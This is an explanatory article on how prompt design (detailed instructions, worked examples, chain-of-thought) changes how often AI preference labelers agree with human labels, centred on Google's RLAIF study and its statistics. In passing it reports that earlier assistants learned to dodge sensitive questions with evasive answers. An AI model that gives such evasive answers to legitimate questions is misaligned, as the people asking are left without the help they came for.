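# How prompt design affects agreement between AI and human preference labels

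## How a language model labels preferences and how agreement is measured

A preference label records which of two texts a reader judged better. Developers of language models collect such labels by the tens of thousands, because people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer even when they cannot explain what makes an answer good. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training on these labels steers a model toward the kind of text people chose. Since 2022, researchers have also used language models to supply the labels. A model in that role, called a *labeler*, reads two candidate texts and picks one. How often its pick matches a person's depends on both the model and the wording of the prompt. Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google measured the effect of the prompt in a paper first released in September 2023 and extended in 2024.

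### From labels to a trained model

In RLHF a label reaches the final model by a detour. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began at OpenAI with a language model that they had fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. They showed hired annotators a post with two candidate summaries and asked which was better. On the verdicts they trained a *reward model*, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Its loss on one pair is

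$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the summary that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score rises above its rival's. Only then did they train the *policy*, the model that writes summaries, by reinforcement learning: it earned the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model it started as. Without the penalty the policy could wander into text unlike anything the reward model had learned to score.

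In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used a language model to do part of the labeling. Their earlier assistants had learned to dodge sensitive questions because crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers, and changing the objective meant collecting new labels. They also argued that nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and work out what they teach as a whole, and that people might need AI help to supervise AI systems that approach or exceed human ability. They wrote 16 short principles and, for each pair of answers to a provocative request, asked a language model which answer better fitted a principle drawn at random. They combined 182,831 of these model comparisons, which covered harmlessness, with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

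That mixture left open whether a model's labels can stand in for people's. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this on summaries in *RLAIF*. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on a language model's labels, then trained a policy against each. The first method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the second is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF summaries to those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and the RLHF summaries 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. AI labels are attractive mostly because they are cheaper. In the later version of the paper, they estimated about 6 US cents per label from a language model, against 67 cents from a commercial annotation service, at 2023 prices.

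### One labeling call

The prompt that Lee and colleagues gave the labeler has up to four parts. The first is the *preamble*, which gives the instructions and may be a single question or a long list of rating criteria. Worked examples, or *exemplars*, can follow, each with a text, two summaries and the correct choice. The post to judge and its two candidate summaries, numbered 1 and 2, come next. The prompt ends with the unfinished line "Preferred Summary=", so that the obvious next character is 1 or 2.

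A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a probability of coming next. Lee and colleagues took the logarithms of the probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2", call them $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and applied the softmax function:

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1$$

Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.60 and −1.01. Exponentiating them gives 0.549 and 0.364. The remaining 0.087 is the probability of other tokens, such as a space or a line break. The softmax excludes it by dividing both numbers by their sum, 0.913, which gives 0.60 for summary 1 and 0.40 for summary 2. This pair is the *soft label*. Rounding it gives a binary label of 1 and 0, meaning that summary 1 is preferred.

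Lee and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two soft labels to offset position bias, the tendency to prefer a candidate because of its place in the order. When a prompt asks for chain-of-thought, the labeler first writes out its reasoning, and a second call that includes this reasoning produces the probabilities.

The reward model trains on the soft label. With a target of 0.60 and 0.40, its loss is lowest when the two scores differ by $\ln(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.41$, so it learns a small difference in quality when the labeler is unsure. With a hard label of 1 and 0, the loss would keep falling as the scores moved further apart, without limit. In the constitutional work, Bai and colleagues normalized the probabilities of answers "(A)" and "(B)" in much the same way. They got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when the labeler gave its verdict without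 reasoning first. They suspected this was because the labeler was calibrated, meaning that an answer it gave 60% probability was right roughly 60% of the time.

### The agreement score

To compare prompts, Lee and colleagues needed one number for each. They called it "AI labeler alignment"; it is the share of test pairs on which the labeler's binary verdict matches the human one, or simply *agreement*:

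$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_x\, p^{\text{AI}}_{i,x} = \arg\max_x\, p^{\text{human}}_{i,x}\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test pairs, $x$ is 1 or 2, and the bracket equals 1 if the two picks match and 0 if they differ. In the example above, the pair adds 1 to the sum if the annotator also chose summary 1. Random guessing gives 50% agreement on average.

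The formula ignores confidence. Soft labels of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same, although they would train the reward model quite differently, so two prompts with equal agreement can still produce different training data. Many of the reported differences between prompts are only a point or two, so sampling noise also matters. The first version of the paper used 2,851 pairs. At 78% agreement, that gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22 / 2851}$, or about 0.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 points either way. Differences between prompts can be somewhat more certain than this suggests, because all prompts are tested on the same pairs, and the easy pairs that they all label correctly don't affect the difference.

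### Tasks and labelers

The summaries come from a dataset that Stiennon and colleagues built from 123,169 Reddit posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, with about 92,000 human comparisons by Lee and colleagues' count. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), the later version of the Google paper, adds helpful and harmless dialogue pairs from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and chose between two responses at each turn. Those on the helpfulness task asked for help with ordinary text work and picked the more helpful and honest response. Those on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the *more harmful* response. The base collection has 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. In its harmlessness prompt, the Google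 team also asks for the more harmful response, so the preferred response is the one the labeler does not pick.

Stiennon and colleagues trained the annotators who labeled summaries, gave them written criteria and corrected them as they worked. A prompt for labeling summaries can therefore repeat the instructions behind the human labels. For dialogue there are few instructions to repeat, because Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers judge what was "helpful" or "harmful" by their own intuition.

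The Google team used PaLM 2, Google's 2023 family of language models, as labelers without any extra training for the task, with the Large size as the default. With the best prompt, Large reached 78.0% agreement on summaries, compared with 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small. Model size mattered far more than the choice of prompt, since the best prompt raised agreement by only 1.9 points over the simplest one on the Large model. For the later version, the team tested prompts on roughly 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task.

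### What 78% is worth

Lee and colleagues judged 78% to be a good score because, they wrote, human inter-annotator agreement on the same dataset was 73–77%. That range comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who found that hired annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Neither number measures agreement between annotators, which was 72% in the data that trained the reward model. Both numbers also cover only pairs in which the same supervised model of 1.3 billion parameters wrote both summaries. In other subsets, agreement between annotators and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the weakest annotators on the hardest pairs, to about 85%.

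A bigger problem is that, for summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only test pairs on which the annotator had expressed high confidence, following a procedure of Stiennon and colleagues. There, annotators marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers set a cutoff for each annotator, above which they expected the annotator's labels to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. If Lee and colleagues' filter selected similar pairs, the fair figure for human agreement is closer to 80% than 75%, and the AI labeler's agreement is slightly below it. Lee and colleagues did not measure human agreement on their own test pairs, so the comparison is only approximate.

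Even in a like-for-like comparison, agreeing with human labels more often than humans agree with each other would be weak evidence of better judgment. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair, so each label reflects one person's quirks and mistakes. Suppose each annotator picks the generally favored summary with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two annotators then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and 72% agreement implies a $q$ of about 0.83. A labeler that always picked the favored summary would match single labels 83% of the time, well above the human figure, simply because its own labels had no random error. If some pairs are harder than others, that rate would be lower. The data roughly fit this model, since taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

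*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) includes the kind of comparison missing here, though for scoring single responses instead of choosing between two. In that study, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 assistant responses, with about five ratings per response. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score more closely (α = 0.583) than individual crowdworkers agreed with the average of their peers (α = 0.320).

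Lee and colleagues report no rate of human agreement for dialogue. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on about 320 test examples. They called this poor and suspected that the sample was harder than their data as a whole. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which uses different data, crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of pairs when judging helpfulness alone and 66.5% when judging safety alone, but on only 61.7% when giving one overall preference. Agreement can be higher on open-ended tasks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), screened contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77% of the time.

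| Source | Who agreed with whom | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with researchers | summaries from one small model | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | summaries from one small model | 73% ± 4 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with each other | reward model's training data | 72% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | training annotators with each other | answers to varied requests | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
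| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | separate annotators with each other | answers to varied requests | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | helpful and harmless dialogue | about 63% |
| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers with each other | helpfulness alone | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers with each other | safety alone | 66.5% |

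The PaLM 2 labeler agreed with human labels about 67% to 72% of the time on the two dialogue tasks, depending on the prompt. This is lower than the 78% for summaries, but it may be close to how often people agree with each other about dialogue.

### Two versions of the paper

The September 2023 version covers only summaries but gives broad advice on prompting. Lee and colleagues concluded that detailed instructions and chain-of-thought raise agreement, while exemplars and *self-consistency* (sampling several chains of thought and averaging the verdicts) do not help and may do harm. They did acknowledge that studying a single task was a limitation, and they left other tasks to later work.

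That later work is the version published in 2024 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. The team renamed its long preamble from "OpenAI" to "Detailed" and kept all eleven agreement figures for summaries unchanged. The results for two dialogue tasks, shown beside those figures, changed the conclusion. The paper now says that chain-of-thought "generally" improves agreement, while the effects of detailed instructions and exemplars vary by task. Each of the three tasks has a different best prompt. The broader 2023 rule holds for the Reddit summaries on which the team first measured it.

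## Detailed instructions and worked examples

The shortest preamble that the Google team tried on summaries, *Base*, has 27 words. It addresses the labeler as an expert summary rater and asks for a 1 or a 2 "to indicate which summary is better". The *Detailed* preamble has about 350 words. It ends with almost the same question, but first it defines four qualities of a good summary:

- *Coherence*: the summary is easy to understand on its own. Grammar errors count against it, though less than being hard to follow.
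- *Accuracy*: it adds nothing that is missing from the post, doesn't mix people up and doesn't mislead.
- *Coverage*: it includes what a reader needs to understand the situation, and it serves the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice.
- *Overall quality*: this takes in the other three and anything else the rater thinks important. A summary that would be hard to improve scores well.

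Lee and colleagues wrote that this text closely mimics the instructions OpenAI gave its human annotators. The AI labeler therefore gets both a fuller explanation of the task and information about what those annotators were told to look for.

For dialogue, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* prints only Base preambles. One asks for the "most helpful and honest response" and the other for the most harmful one.

### Scores without chain-of-thought

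Seven of the team's eleven prompts ask for a verdict with no reasoning first. Their agreement with human labels was:

| Task | Exemplars | Base | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | none | 76.1% | 77.4% |
| Summaries | 1 | 76.0% | 76.2% |
| Summaries | 2 | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Summaries | 8 | not tested | 69.8% |
| Helpfulness | none | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Helpfulness | 1 | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Helpfulness | 2 | 66.8% | 67.3% |
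| Harmlessness | none | 69.4% | 70.1% |
| Harmlessness | 1 | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| Harmlessness | 2 | 72.1% | 71.6% |

Without exemplars, switching from the Base prompt to the Detailed prompt raises agreement by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 points on harmlessness, and lowers it by 0.2 points on helpfulness. With one exemplar, the gain on summaries shrinks to 0.2 points and the other two effects reverse, with Detailed 0.5 points ahead on helpfulness and 0.2 points behind on harmlessness.

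### What a difference of 1.3 points is worth

A gain of 1.3 points on 2,851 summary pairs is about 37 pairs. If the team had tested the two preambles on separate samples, each result would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. The standard error of the difference would then be $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.8^2} \approx 1.1$ points, so a 1.3-point gain could easily be due to chance.

The team tested both on the same pairs, however, so only the pairs on which the two prompts give different verdicts affect the result. On each of those, exactly one prompt matches the human label, because there are only two candidates. Let $b$ be the number of these pairs that Detailed gets right and $c$ the number that Base gets right. With $n$ pairs in total,

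$$\text{difference} = \frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{n}$$

The standard error here assumes that the prompts are equally good, so that each differing pair is a coin flip. (Statisticians know this as McNemar's test.) The published scores fix $b - c$ at about 37 but leave $b + c$ open, and the conclusion depends on it:

| Pairs with different verdicts | Detailed right | Base right | Standard error | Gain in standard errors |
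|---|---|---|---|---|
| 143 (5%) | 90 | 53 | 0.42 points | 3.1 |
| 285 (10%) | 161 | 124 | 0.59 points | 2.2 |
| 571 (20%) | 304 | 267 | 0.84 points | 1.5 |

The gain is significant at the usual 5% level if the two prompts give different verdicts on fewer than about 356 pairs, or one in eight. Neither version of the paper reports how many verdicts differ. The dialogue effects are weaker still. On 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, the loss of 0.2 points on helpfulness is only six to eight pairs. The gain of 0.7 points on harmlessness would be significant only if the two prompts gave the same verdict on at least 95% of pairs.

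### Task complexity or inside knowledge

If the 1.3-point gain is real, detailed instructions help on summaries but hardly at all on dialogue. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* suggests that this is because judging summaries is more complex, while helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to grasp. The paper does not test this explanation, and it is not obviously right. The crowdworkers who produced the helpfulness labels could ask for almost anything an assistant can do in text, from answering a question to editing a document or talking through a decision. Judging a summary of a Reddit post is a much narrower task.

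The labeler also agrees with people less often on dialogue than on summaries, though one would expect more agreement if dialogue were the easier task. This is weak evidence, however, because the team kept only high-confidence pairs for summaries, and the dialogue labels may be noisier.

Another explanation is that the Detailed preamble helps because it repeats the annotators' own instructions. A labeler with only the Base preamble could not easily infer from the word "better" that OpenAI's annotators were supposed to forgive bad grammar in a clear summary and check that a summary of a request for advice still reads as a request.

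The dialogue raters had almost no guidance of this kind and mostly went by their own intuition. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by the quality of their writing, without checking how well the workers' choices matched anyone else's. They did tell the raters that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. The Base preamble for helpfulness, which includes the words "helpful and honest", therefore already contains most of what the human raters had to go on.

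More detailed instructions could even reduce the labeler's agreement with these raters. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, and that they rewarded evasive answers, which the team later tried to train away. A preamble that stressed factual accuracy, or told the labeler to mark down evasive answers, might improve the labeler's judgment but lower its agreement score.

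Both explanations predict a gain on summaries and little or none on dialogue, so the scores alone can't separate them. One test would be to write an equally long summary preamble without looking at OpenAI's instructions. If the gain came from inside knowledge, most of it should disappear. The inside-knowledge explanation has better support for now because it rests on a documented difference between the datasets. Neither explains why agreement on summaries drops from 77.4% to 76.2%, almost back to the Base level, when a single exemplar is added to the Detailed preamble. The definitions are still in the prompt, so either the exemplar interferes with them or some of the original 1.3-point gain was noise.

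### Exemplars

The team picked its exemplars by hand to cover a range of topics. With the Base preamble, adding two exemplars lowered agreement by 0.4 points on summaries, or about 11 pairs, and by 1.0 point on helpfulness. Agreement with this preamble fell steadily on both tasks as exemplars were added. The paper describes the two tasks this way overall, but with the Detailed preamble, one exemplar made no difference on helpfulness, and two exemplars did very slightly better than one on summaries.

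The result is much clearer with eight exemplars, where agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%, 7.6 points below the same preamble with none. That difference is about 217 pairs, far too many to be due to chance. The team checked that the whole prompt fitted within the labeler's context length, so none of it was cut off. But a post and its two summaries average 304 words, so eight exemplars of that length would put over 2,400 words between the instructions and the pair to be judged.

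To test whether poor exemplars explained the lack of a gain at 1-shot, the team ran the Base 1-shot prompt on summaries ten times, each time with a different exemplar drawn at random. The best trial reached 76.1%, the same as with no exemplar. If a random exemplar were as likely to help as to hurt, the chance that none of the ten would help would be about one in a thousand. The true chance is higher because all ten trials are compared with one zero-shot score on one set of pairs, and if that score was high by luck, every trial looks worse. Even so, the choice of exemplar is unlikely to explain the lack of a gain at 1-shot. It could still explain the fall at 8-shot, since the team reports only one score there and no trials with other sets of eight.

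Harmlessness is the exception. With the Base preamble, agreement rose from 69.4% to 71.7% with one exemplar and 72.1% with two. With the Detailed preamble, it rose by about 1.5 points. The paper's text puts the best gain on this task at 1.7 points, but its table shows 2.7. The text and table match for the other two tasks, so the 1.7 is probably an error. On 3,000 pairs, a gain of 2.7 points is 81 pairs, which would be close to two standard errors even if the two prompts disagreed as often as their scores allow. The evidence for this effect is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the gain from detailed instructions on summaries.

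The team guesses that the labeler already understood summaries and helpfulness well enough that exemplars were useless or distracting. By that reasoning, it still had something to learn about harmlessness. This may have been the meaning of "preferred", because the printed prompt's preamble asks for the *most harmful* response but the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". Without exemplars, a labeler has to work out that "preferred" here means "worse".

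In the first exemplar, a user asks how to embezzle money. The response marked as preferred explains how embezzlers do it, and the other dodges the question. In the second, a user wants to put ransomware on someone's computer. The response marked as preferred gives instructions for taking over the machine, while the other describes what ransomware is and promises tips on protection.

The exemplars may have helped more by clarifying a confusing prompt than by teaching the labeler about harm. The labeler scored 69.4% zero-shot, so it usually got the direction right without them, but a few reversed verdicts could produce a gap of this size. Rewriting the last line of the prompt would be an easy way to test this explanation, but the team reports no such test. The exemplars also brought no gain in prompts that asked for chain-of-thought.

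### Templates from other research groups

Base and Detailed are only two of many ways to word the question. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) tested templates that other researchers had used to compare models, eight for summaries and ten for helpfulness. It ran each template with three OpenAI models on 1,000 pairs per task, from the same two collections the Google team used.

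Their main measure is stricter than the Google team's because the judge must pick the human's choice in both orders of presentation. They also report a looser measure, which takes the verdict from one of the two orders at random and is closer to the agreement score used here. On the looser measure, GPT-4o matched the human label on 73.7% of summary pairs with its best template and 69.5% with its fifth best. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored between 66.7% and 71.5% with its five best templates. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain, but the spread is still several times the 1.3-point difference between Base and Detailed. Some combinations of model and template scored below 20% on the strict measure.

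Longer templates did not reliably do better. GPT-4o's best template for summaries came from Rafailov and colleagues and is quite short. It asks which summary better covers the most important points without irrelevant details, and adds that a good summary is "both precise and concise". The fifth-best template, from Wang and colleagues, has more instructions, but nearly all of them are about impartiality, such as ignoring order and length and not favoring certain names, and none describe a good summary. This fits the idea that instructions help when they convey what the raters valued, but it is only suggestive because the templates also differ in format and in how they ask for an explanation.

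On helpfulness, Wei and colleagues found a different order. A template from Guo and colleagues came first with GPT-4o, at 61.8% on the strict measure, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' wording for chat reached about 57.5%. In another of the ten templates, Shen and colleagues take several sentences to define a helpful response as one that stays on topic, fits the conversation and leaves out irrelevant detail. None of the five best of the 30 combinations of model and template uses it, but one pairs GPT-4o-mini with Rafailov and colleagues' template, in which they simply ask which response is more helpful. This matches the Google result, obtained with different models and wording, that detailed instructions help little on this task.

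### More exemplars with newer models

PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and newer models might make better use of exemplars. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) offers some evidence, though on a different kind of judgment. In that study, language models rated short stories one at a time, from 1 to 5, on qualities such as empathy and engagement. The exemplars came from a set of 97 stories with human ratings and were chosen to cover a range of scores. The models were tested on the remaining 80% of the set.

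With Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.573 with five exemplars, 0.606 with seven and 0.578 with ten. (A correlation of 1 means the same ordering as people, and 0 means no relation.) The correlation did not improve steadily with more exemplars, nor did it collapse as PaLM 2's did with eight. With fewer than 80 test stories, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the three are hard to tell apart. Ten exemplars gave the highest correlation for empathy but the lowest for engagement. The study did not test this model without exemplars, so these results can't show whether exemplars helped.

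They then used five judge configurations on 60 new pairs of stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through problems before answering, and the other came from a model without that training. Seven human readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their overall votes. The combined judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. Individually, the five configurations favored the reasoning models in 87% to 99% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie.

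The prompt may still make a difference despite this result. The five configurations varied the underlying model, the number of exemplars and the use of chain-of-thought, and three of them used the same Llama model. The paper reports no test of differently worded instructions. The readers also agreed with one another on only about 52% of overall preferences, barely above chance, so no prompt could have produced close agreement with them. The exemplars were out of date, since they came from a collection of human stories and the output of 2023-era models, where differences in quality were large. On the newer stories, judges that had tracked human ratings fairly well on that collection still showed a strong preference that the human readers did not share.

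## Reasoning before the verdict and the best prompt's effect on training

Four of the Google team's eleven prompts have the labeler write out its reasoning before it chooses. Chain-of-thought prompting helps language models with arithmetic, where each written step can produce a result used in the next. It is less obvious that writing out the reasoning should help a model predict which summary a person liked.

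### The two-step call

For chain-of-thought, the team replaced the prompt's usual ending, "Preferred Summary=", with a request for an explanation. With the Detailed preamble, the team lists the four qualities of a good summary in this request and asks the labeler to explain which summary is better. The labeler generates a rationale by choosing the most probable token at each step. In a second call, it is given the original prompt, the rationale and the usual ending, and the team computes the soft label as before. The rationales average 61 tokens, or a few short sentences, and account for about 13% of the team's estimated cost per label.

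When these prompts include exemplars, each exemplar has a sample rationale. The one printed in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* gives both summaries a grade on each of the four qualities, with a reason for every grade, before stating which summary is better.

A faulty rationale can still lead to a sensible verdict. In one of the paper's examples, the writer of a Reddit post worries that his or her girlfriend, who has yet to start college, will meet someone else. Without an exemplar, the labeler rejected summary 1 partly for saying that she has graduated, which the summary does not say. With one exemplar, the labeler avoided this mistake but still rated summary 2 higher. Bai and colleagues noticed something similar in their constitutional work when a model criticized its own answers before rewriting them. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

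The zero-shot rationale in the Reddit example also starts with the verdict that summary 2 is better, and the reasons follow. A language model writes from left to right, so those reasons could not have influenced the verdict. They could matter only if the labeler reversed its written choice in the second call. The helpfulness prompt guards against this by requesting a discussion of each response before the choice.

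### Why Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities

Relying on one rationale also makes the labeler look more certain than it is. If $r$ stands for a rationale the labeler might write, its overall probability of choosing candidate 1 is

$$P(1) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(1 \mid r)$$

Suppose that 60% of the model's possible rationales favor candidate 1, and that the second call always gives the candidate favored by the rationale a probability of 0.98. The sum over rationales is then 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60, but a label based on a single rationale is either 0.98 or 0.02. The binary verdict is the same as long as the rationale is one of the majority, so agreement need not fall, but the soft label no longer shows that the choice was close.

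In 2022, Bai and colleagues asked their labeler to think step by step and gave it several hand-written examples. The labeler usually stated its choice in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Models trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The team therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A range of 20% to 80% helped a little, but the narrower range worked better.

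A label of 0.98 pushes the reward model toward a score difference of $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.9$. Clamping the label to 0.60 lowers that target to 0.41. But clamping doesn't recover the lost information about which choices were close. If nearly every probability starts out near 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label will be 0.60 or 0.40, whether the choice was easy or hard.

The model trained with chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained without them. Even this small difference may not come from the reasoning. For the chain-of-thought labels, Bai and colleagues used a model already trained with human feedback, because it wrote better rationales. For the other labels, they used a model without that training.

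### Gains with each prompt

The Google team's four chain-of-thought prompts produced the following agreement scores. The figures in parentheses are the changes from the same prompt without reasoning.

| Preamble | Exemplars | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 77.5% (+1.4) | 69.1% (+1.3) | 70.6% (+1.2) |
| Detailed | none | 78.0% (+0.6) | 67.8% (+0.2) | 70.1% (0.0) |
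| Detailed | 1 | 77.4% (+1.2) | 67.4% (−0.2) | 69.9% (−1.6) |
| Detailed | 2 | 76.8% (+0.5) | 67.4% (+0.1) | 69.2% (−2.4) |

Across the three tasks in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, chain-of-thought reasoning raised agreement in eight of the twelve comparisons, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The paper's introduction says that chain-of-thought "consistently improves" agreement, which is true of summaries but not of all three tasks. The results section qualifies this claim, saying that on dialogue, reasoning helps only with the Base preamble.

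The gains with Base are probably real. Each is small enough to be doubtful by itself, but the gains on three separate sets of pairs are nearly equal. Even if reasoning changed the verdict on a fifth of all pairs, the average gain of 1.3 points would be about 2.7 standard errors.

On summaries, the Detailed preamble alone adds 1.3 points to the Base score and reasoning alone adds 1.4, but together they add only 1.9. Their effects may overlap because both direct the labeler's attention to particular qualities. The overlap would be greater if the team used the same request for an explanation with both preambles, because that request names coherence, accuracy and coverage. Some of the gain credited to reasoning would then come from the request itself, which serves as a very short set of instructions.

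On the harmlessness task, adding reasoning to the prompt with two exemplars cut agreement from 71.6% to 69.2%, slightly below the plain Base prompt. That is a loss of 72 agreements on 3,000 pairs, which is hard to attribute to chance. The task's reversed wording may be the cause. If the exemplars helped by showing that "preferred" means "more harmful", writing an explanation gives the labeler more chances to revert to the ordinary meaning. The team does not explain the drop.

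The best prompt for each task was therefore:

- Summaries: Detailed with reasoning and no exemplars, at 78.0%.
- Helpfulness: Base with reasoning and no exemplars, at 69.1%.
- Harmlessness: Base with two exemplars and no reasoning, at 72.1%.

The team used these three prompts to label the data for its main training runs. Their reported scores are probably a little too high, because the team chose each prompt using the same pairs it reports scores on. For summaries, Base plus reasoning scored only 0.5 points below the winning prompt, a difference of about 14 pairs.

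### Choosing and scoring

Later studies of reasoning in language-model judges seem to contradict one another, partly because they asked the judges to do different things. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. When the judges scored each response from 1 to 9, they did better without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases.

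The likely reason is the loss of uncertainty described above. A judge that slightly prefers one response may give both a 7 as the most probable score, but put more probability on 8 for the one it prefers. Writing an explanation first tends to concentrate the probability on one score, so the slight preference disappears. On RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs for judges, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one.

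Lee and colleagues' labeler, however, chose between responses rather than scoring them. Wang and colleagues tested this format too. Their other test set was MT-Bench, from which they kept only pairs with unanimous human verdicts. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly.

| Judge | RewardBench, with explanation | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with explanation | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
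| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

Explanations helped in seven of these eight comparisons. The three small models did much better with them, while GPT-4o gained on one test set and lost on the other. So the result that best matches the Google setup supports reasoning, at least for weaker judges, even though the paper's main conclusion is that reasoning often hurts.

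### Prompted explanations and trained reasoning

PaLM 2 wrote a few sentences because the prompt asked for them. Reasoning models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and their gains as judges can be much larger. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used three small models from the Qwen 3 family, which can run with this "thinking" switched on or off. Thinking raised average accuracy on RewardBench by about 10 points for each of them. These are the results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters:

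| Category | Plain prompt | 7 exemplars | Written rubric | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Almost all of the improvement is in two categories, Chat Hard and Reasoning. Chat Hard contains pairs in which the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one, and Reasoning consists of mathematics and coding problems. A judge can often settle such a pair by working out the answer and checking which response gives it.

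On Safety, thinking added 3.5 points and a written rubric added 11.1. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the rubric's definition of a proper refusal, which also counts refusing a harmless request as a mistake. A judge can't deduce such a rule by thinking longer if the labelers could reasonably have chosen a different one. This fits the inside-knowledge explanation for the Detailed preamble's gain on summaries.

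In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three collections of test pairs. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, but it helped little and sometimes hurt on safety and factual knowledge. In the individual cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had something to verify, was unnecessary when the better answer was obvious, and did harm when the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

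A 10-point gain on RewardBench therefore can't be used to predict how much a reasoning model would gain on the Google team's tasks. Judging summaries does involve some checking, since a labeler can compare each claim with the post, and this may be why reasoning helped on summaries with every prompt. But the choice between two decent summaries depends in large part on the individual annotator's taste. Neither Qwen study used the Reddit summaries or Anthropic's dialogue pairs, so the effect of trained reasoning on agreement with those labels is still unknown.

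Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested the consistency of thirteen judges by measuring how often they contradicted themselves when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. They then told the judges to give a verdict without explaining it. On easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, ten of the thirteen became less consistent. On hard pairs, where one model had written both answers, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent.

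Feng and colleagues' results only roughly fit their conclusion that weaker models need the explanation and the strongest can do without it. GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent judge on hard pairs, yet its contradictions fell by 17% when it stopped explaining. A judge can also be consistent without agreeing with people, since one that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself.

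### The training test

The Google team tested once, on summaries, whether labels from a better prompt train a better model. They trained one policy with labels from the plain Base prompt (76.1% agreement) and another with labels from the Detailed prompt with reasoning (78.0%). Human evaluators preferred the second policy's summaries 59% of the time.

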